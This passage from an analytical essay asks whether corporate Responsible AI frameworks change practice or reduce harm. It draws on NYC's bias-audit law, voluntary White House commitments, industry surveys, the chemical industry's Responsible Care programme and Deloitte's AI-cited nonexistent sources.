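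For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 116 by early November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

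These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and two could rent identical software but only one need an audit. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool at all, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

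One firm did report a change in practice. It used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to audit the people who read their applications instead.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but publishing a ratio of 0.60 could help someone sue for discrimination, so an employer with a bad result may reasonably fear a lawsuit more than the fine.

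Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is, as Gerchick and colleagues point out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is exactly 0.80. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and none of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67.

The city also did little to find violations. New York's state comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's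 staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

The law was therefore close to voluntary in practice for those two years. Its results are weak evidence against legal penalties in general, because employers had little reason to expect a penalty.

Stronger enforcement may now provide a better test. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. If many more employers publish audits over the next two years while the law's wording stays the same, enforcement will probably be the reason. Researchers would still need to check whether those employers repaired or dropped any tools.

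### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The subjects included red teaming, public reporting and the security of model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a thief would need to copy it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

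The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, at 13%. Model-weight security averaged 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its description of the individual scores.)

The scores depend on what companies publish, so they can be too low or too high. A company could guard its weights well but score low because it keeps the details secret, for good reason. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators for watermarking them, which helped raise that average to 92%. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which is information they would also want to publish to attract customers.

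One indicator comes close to measuring a shift in authority. To pass it, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the power to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Some of the other 14 companies may have given their teams similar powers without saying so publicly.

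The study has no measurements from before the companies signed, so it can't show how much the commitments changed. A company that already did red teaming in 2022 scored the same as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently.

### How a programme becomes paperwork

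Organisation scholars call a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice "decoupling". Smith and colleagues link it to ethics washing, but the gap can also develop without a company intending it.

Suppose customers and regulators start asking a bank how it keeps its models fair. Documents are the easiest thing to show them, so the bank publishes a policy and adds an impact assessment form to its release process. Its bonuses still reward product managers for launching on time. Filling in the form from memory takes an afternoon, while running the tests properly takes three weeks. The reviewer has forty open cases and approves the first few weak forms without comment. Other teams hear about this, and soon nobody spends three weeks on the tests. After two years the bank has 200 completed forms and has released the same models it would have released without them.

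In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that a lack of time and money was turning their work into box-ticking. The gap between the two maturity scores in Accenture's *Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* is consistent with this, although the scoring rules explain part of the gap.

Organisations make the problem worse when they count documents as progress. A 2026 state audit found weaknesses in how New York City governs its own use of AI, including its reliance on agencies to report which tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The city needs that list, but a longer list doesn't show that any agency tested or changed a tool.

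### What happens when reviewers lose their leverage

Academic publishing makes it unusually easy to see how people respond to an ethics review they can escape. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. If the conference rejects the paper, its authors can submit it elsewhere, to reviewers who may never hear about the flag.

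*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that their authors resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from their data or adding safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

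The 17% may understate the effect of the flags, because the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned after a flag. The study also left out flagged papers that the conference accepted. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case ignoring them did no harm. A company can also give its reviewers much more power over a project than a conference has.

The pattern still suggests a loophole that companies should close. For example, a bank team whose model fails review could rename the project and submit it to another reviewer. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and the bank could likewise record every failed review in its inventory. They also propose an ethics review before the main work begins, which is when practitioners in *Making the Right Thing* rejected some AI ideas.

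### Authority, penalties and outside checks

If someone has the authority to stop a release over a weak form, three weeks of testing become the product manager's quicker route to launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* similarly recommends that organisations judge their governance by its influence on development rather than its visibility.

Penalties give executives a reason to grant that authority, but they have to be likely as well as large. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in 100 chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit.

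Outside checks make penalties more likely if the checkers have the skill and access to find problems. New York's department read published summaries and missed most of what the comptroller's staff found. It has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could reveal, for example, that recruiters never look beyond the software's top ten candidates, which would be hard to tell from a table of ratios.

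Legal pressure alone can lead companies to comply only on paper. Deng and colleagues describe a small number of studies in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the skills to do it. Practitioners in other studies, however, used the risk of breaking the law to secure funding for their work. A law can evidently lead a company to require fairness testing, but someone inside the company still has to fund it.

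Authority to stop a release is probably the most important of these conditions. A company that grants it voluntarily can change its behaviour without a regulator, and regulators can't attend every release meeting. But executives can take the authority back when a launch matters enough to them, and outside penalties discourage this.

### Paper first, practice later

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that paperwork is a normal first stage. A policy gives a junior data scientist something to cite when arguing with a product manager. A new post may attract someone who wants to do the job properly. Reviewers may ignore a form in its first year but use it to ask serious questions in its third.

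Some evidence supports such frameworks. Deng and colleagues found a shift to routine procedures, including fairness testing. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident. Some developers now do it out of habit, especially where their employers support it. A researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 heard from them of a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But most of the other studies used interviews with different people at different companies. New laws and the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain much of the change.

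*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes one assessment, in which researchers and staff at a municipality drew diagrams of how information and responsibility moved through its recruitment process. Three months later, staff reported new formal checkpoints and documentation routines, and managers had used the assessment to find gaps in information. The checkpoints are promising because they could stop a bad decision. However, the study had no comparison municipality, and three months is too short to tell whether staff will keep using the checkpoints.

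To test the defenders' claim, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years, recording when each policy, post and form appeared and what happened to projects. They would also have to compare the results with those of similar companies that adopted the structures later. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways the bank's figures might develop.

| | Year 1 | Year 3, if practice follows | Year 3, if it stays paperwork |
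|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments completed | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Projects sent back for changes | 1 | 24 | 2 |
| Launches delayed by a failed test | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Planted faults caught, out of 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The last row is included because the number of projects sent back is ambiguous, as a count of Accenture's refusals would be. Submitting ten models with known faults would help the bank interpret that number.

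The defenders should also say how long practice may take to catch up. Without a deadline, they can explain any failure by saying the company needs more time. Two years seems generous for a bank that has already written its rule, named its reviewer and bought the software. If by then no failed test has delayed a launch and the planted faults are still getting through, the bank should stop describing its programme as early-stage.

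## Whether such frameworks reduce harm

A company can change how it works and still harm as many people as before. The bank might delay seven launches over failed tests, but if the tests compare men with women and the model mainly harms recent immigrants, the delays do little to help them. Evidence about harm is also harder to get than evidence about conduct, because companies hold most of the information about their AI's errors.

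### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would measure harm without relying on companies' own reports. It would compare companies that adopted a framework with similar companies that did not, both before and after adoption. Without data from before adoption, researchers could not tell whether the framework made companies safer or whether safer companies were more likely to adopt it.

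Customer service chatbots would be a good place to start because anyone can question them. Researchers could test the chatbots of 100 companies about to adopt a framework and 100 that are not, by asking about refunds and checking the answers against each company's published policy, then repeat the test a year later. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2% among the adopters and from 4% to 3% among the others, the framework would probably account for one percentage point of the adopters' two-point drop.

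Counting the incidents that companies report is easier but can give the wrong answer. A company that looks for harm finds more of it, and a company that uses more AI has more chances to cause it. The table shows both effects at two invented banks, Bank A with no framework and Bank B with a good one.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful errors per model | 10 | 5 |
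| Harmful errors in total | 100 | 200 |
| Share the bank detects | 20% | 80% |
| Errors the bank reports | 20 | 160 |

Bank B reports eight times as many errors as Bank A, although its models are twice as safe. Dividing by the number of models still makes Bank B look worse, with four reported errors per model to Bank A's two, because Bank B detects a much larger share of its errors.

Even with perfect detection, Bank B causes twice as much harm in total. If a framework makes each model safer but also gives the bank the confidence to use four times as many, more people may be harmed. Accenture presents wider use of AI as a benefit of Responsible AI, so a study should report total harm as well as the rate. It should also estimate how many mistakes people made in the same jobs before the models replaced them.

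### Surveys by Infosys and EY

The most direct evidence comes from firms that sell Responsible AI services. Infosys, an Indian IT services and consulting company, surveyed about 1,500 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion in March and April 2025. According to *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (Infosys, 2025), "leaders" in Responsible AI can expect 39% lower financial losses from AI incidents, and incidents that are 18% less severe.

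Only 25 companies in the survey were leaders, and the 39% figure may be based on even fewer, because it comes from a chart that covers 1,029 of the 1,502 respondents. The figure refers to the cost of incidents per AI initiative, not a company's total losses, according to a separate infographic (Infosys, 2025).

Leaders lost an average of $10,700 per initiative. "Followers", which met about three-quarters of Infosys's standards, averaged $17,600, the same as "beginners", which met only some of them. If better practice steadily reduced losses, followers should have lost less than beginners. Companies might benefit only once they meet the last few standards, but with so few leaders, the difference is at least as likely to be due to chance. The severity ratings are more encouraging. On a seven-point scale, they fall from 4.7 for beginners to 4.0 for followers and 3.9 for leaders, although executives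 were rating their own companies' incidents.

Dividing losses by the number of initiatives can also make companies with equal losses look different. A company that loses $1 million across 57 initiatives loses about $17,500 per initiative, while one that loses the same amount across 93 loses about $10,800. Infosys found a correlation between maturity and the number of initiatives, but did not publish the leaders' average.

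Companies with more than 25 people in their Responsible AI teams had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggests, reasonably, that larger teams handle more projects and detect more incidents. Better detection could also mean that the leaders' true advantage is larger than 39%, while dividing by initiatives could mean that it is smaller, and the survey can't show which effect is stronger.

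In the summer of 2025, EY surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries at companies with revenue above $1 billion. EY (2025) gives the survey months as July and August in one place and August and September in another. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies with a clear set of principles experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without one.

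The 30% seems to refer to the number of kinds of risk, such as biased outputs or breaches of AI regulations. If so, a fault that affected ten customers would count as much as one that affected ten million. EY does not give the size of the group without principles, but it was probably a minority, since the average company had seven of EY's ten Responsible AI measures in place.

EY also found that companies with losses above $10 million had on average 4.5 out of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for companies that lost $1 million or less. Missing controls may well have caused some of the larger losses. But a company that lost over $10 million has probably investigated and found which controls it lacked, while a luckier company may still believe that its controls work.

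The two surveys differ widely on how much companies lose. In EY's, 64% of companies had lost more than $1 million, and the average loss was about $4.4 million. In Infosys's, 26% had lost more than $1 million over two years, and the average was about $800,000. EY's wider coverage of countries is unlikely to explain such a gap, since both surveys covered large companies in the same year. The answers probably depend on what executives counted as a loss from AI. For example, 55% of EY's respondents reported damage to their company's sustainability goals, which EY includes in its list of risks. Neither report prints the wording of its question about losses.

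Both surveys measured what incidents cost companies, which can be very different from the harm they do to other people. If the bank's model wrongly rejects 100 good borrowers and none of them complains, the bank's executive has no incident to report.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents don't depend on executives' answers, but they include only harms that somebody has noticed and publicised. The incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* averaged about five reports each. A wrong refund answer that costs one passenger £50 will rarely attract that much attention. The databases also tend to miss confidential settlements, faults staff catch before release, and harms the victims don't know about. Famous companies are probably overrepresented because journalists watch them more closely.

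A database also lacks the figures to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Five incidents at a company that makes a million automated decisions a year are more worrying than five equally serious incidents at a company that makes a billion. Few companies publish how many automated decisions they make.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents with companies' statements to investors, but a company can disclose a risk without doing anything to control it. No published study appears to have compared incident rates at companies with strong and weak AI governance while allowing for how much AI each company used.

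Such a study would need a very large sample. Suppose 2% of companies with weak governance have a publicised incident each year, and good governance halves that rate. With 500 companies in each group, researchers would expect ten incidents in the weakly governed group and five in the well-governed one. Even if governance made no difference, chance would split 15 incidents at least that unevenly about three times in ten. To have a good chance of detecting the effect within a year, researchers would need roughly 2,300 companies in each group.

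### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have better data on similar programmes in older industries. The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

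The codes set out what companies should do, but not how far they should reduce their pollution. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short during the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

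Chemical firms that joined Responsible Care, their industry's self-regulation programme, were dirtier than comparable firms, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme made things worse. None of their analyses showed members improving faster.

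Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole chemical industry during the period, including among firms that had not joined Responsible Care. Researchers who studied only members might have attributed this industry-wide decline to the programme.

The companies reported their own emissions, as the law required, so the figures were not fully independent. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study's models also explained only a small part of the variation in firms' progress.

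A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joined, it used factors that made joining more likely but should not have affected pollution in any other way, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year. The estimate depends on those factors having no other effect on pollution. If firms that joined the association early also had older equipment, for example, the equipment could explain part of the difference.

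The results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because an explosion damages their own plant and injures their own staff, while the costs of routine pollution fall mostly on people nearby.

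When the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (2002) covered the research on pollution, a defender of Responsible Care replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 participating and non-participating facilities before and after that change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found the same across 1,460 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so both versions could have missed a modest improvement. Certification also had less room to reduce accidents if the programme was already preventing many of them.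 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an outside audit of a company's AI management will reduce harm.

Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good fences make good neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did less damage to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could therefore benefit from the programme even if it did not reduce air pollution near their plants.

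The four-pillar model resembles the early version of Responsible Care, since companies set their own limits and judge their own progress. Responsible Care, however, covered a whole trade association, while one company can adopt the four pillars alone and so has less opportunity to benefit from other companies' good reputation. But outsiders would find failure much harder to detect, because no law makes a bank publish how many creditworthy applicants its model rejects each year.

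### Safety certificates and software maturity

Research on workplace safety is more favourable to certification. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain processes but did not set a level of performance.

Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, reports that safer companies were more likely to adopt the standard, and that each additional injury or illness made adoption in the next two years 21% less likely. After certification, companies had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than similar companies without a certificate. Matching similar companies reduces earlier differences only in characteristics that researchers can measure, so unusually careful managers could explain part of the 20% difference.

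This is probably the best reason to expect some benefit from an AI management standard. However, an injured worker knows about the injury, and the employer usually finds out. When a loan model wrongly rejects someone, often neither the applicant nor the bank realises the decision was wrong, so the bank has less to learn from.

Maturity stages also have a longer history in software. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates organisations from level 1, where staff improvise, to level 5, where they measure their processes and continually improve them. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter) analysed 7,545 defects in one large system that a software company built over 20 years, as the company rose from level 1 to level 5.

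In large projects, severe faults made up about 69% of the defects found before delivery at maturity level 1, but only 44% at level 5. In small projects, the share hardly changed. The data are unusually good because the developer and the customer checked each other's records, and outside teams assessed the company's maturity. But the study covered only one company, and better tools or other changes over 20 years may have contributed to the improvement.

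The share of severe defects can also fall even if no severe defects are prevented. Suppose inspectors find 100 defects, 60 of them severe. If better inspection then reveals another 40 trivial ones, the severe share drops from 60% to 43%. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because earlier research had found improvements in overall quality. In *Effects of process maturity on quality, cycle time, and effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products from a large IT company and found that higher maturity went with higher quality. The better processes took extra work, but the company saved more by having fewer faults to fix.

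The 20-year study also suggests that mature processes are least useful when the customer's requirements are vague. Among defects found before delivery, the share that were severe fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5 when requirements were clear, but barely changed when they were vague. Vague requirements did not significantly weaken the benefit for defects found after delivery, so the pattern is not conclusive.

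Such frameworks make sense for AI. A train company can specify the correct refund deadline, and a disciplined team can check every answer the AI gives against it. But a bank's promise of fair treatment is vague, so unless someone chooses how to measure fairness, the bank could reach the highest maturity stage and still reject the wrong people.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

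Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm that advises clients on responsible AI, had a public failure in 2025. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the firm in December 2024 to review a system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations, including its software. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July, cited two books and an article that did not exist. One of the books appeared on five pages. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, credits a researcher with spotting the errors.

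In a letter of 2 September, which the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Everyone on the team had received training in using generative AI responsibly, which covered the importance of checking outputs against source materials. Staff had reviewed the outputs and corrected some errors, but missed others.

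Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI, according to correspondence released by DEWR (2025). DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but a senior official wrote that Deloitte had not told the department that generative AI caused the citation errors. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, and Deloitte did so. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations.

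In October, Deloitte Australia's chief executive apologised for the report's quality. Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) accepts responsibility for a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". This is hard to reconcile with the September letter, in which Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with company policy. If staff followed the procedure, it needs another step, such as looking up every cited work; if they skipped part of it, Deloitte needs a way to block reports from going out until the review is complete.

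The case shows that a firm can have training, a disclosure policy and a review process, and still send a client invented sources. It can't show how often this happens, or whether Deloitte would have made more mistakes without its controls. Outsiders don't know how many reports Deloitte used AI in that year or how many of those contained invented sources, so they can't tell whether the controls worked well, with one such report in 10,000, for example, or badly, with 500.

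Invented references are also unusually easy to catch, because a scholar can immediately tell that she never wrote a book credited to her. An outsider would have found it much harder to spot a mistake in the AI-assisted analysis of the department's code.

### Harms to outsiders and harms across companies

Deloitte's client could complain and get some of its money back. Rotterdam's welfare recipients and the Turkish news outlets that lost readers who came through Google's search were not paying customers and had no such leverage.

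King and Lenox saw a similar problem in the chemical industry, where companies created Responsible Care to protect their shared reputation. The companies cared about pollution only as far as it damaged that reputation, and a trade association can improve an industry's image without reducing pollution.

A shared reputation also gives each company less reason to act. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails. A chatbot maker that cuts its safety budget keeps all the savings, while any loss of public trust hurts its competitors too.

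Other harms only appear when someone looks at several companies together. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 25% of good borrowers. If their models make unrelated mistakes, about 1.6% of good borrowers will be rejected by all three. If the banks rent the same model and feed it the same data, all three will reject the same 25%, who will then be unable to borrow from any of them. Each bank's own tests would give the same results in both cases, so a bank could not detect the difference even with an excellent internal framework.

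Finding such a harm requires data from all three banks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory body was backed by a government regulator. The body twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power involved fewer companies and less competition than banking does, so the arrangement might not transfer easily. But a financial regulator could ask the three banks for their lists of rejected applicants, count the people who appear on all three, and check whether the banks had used the same model.
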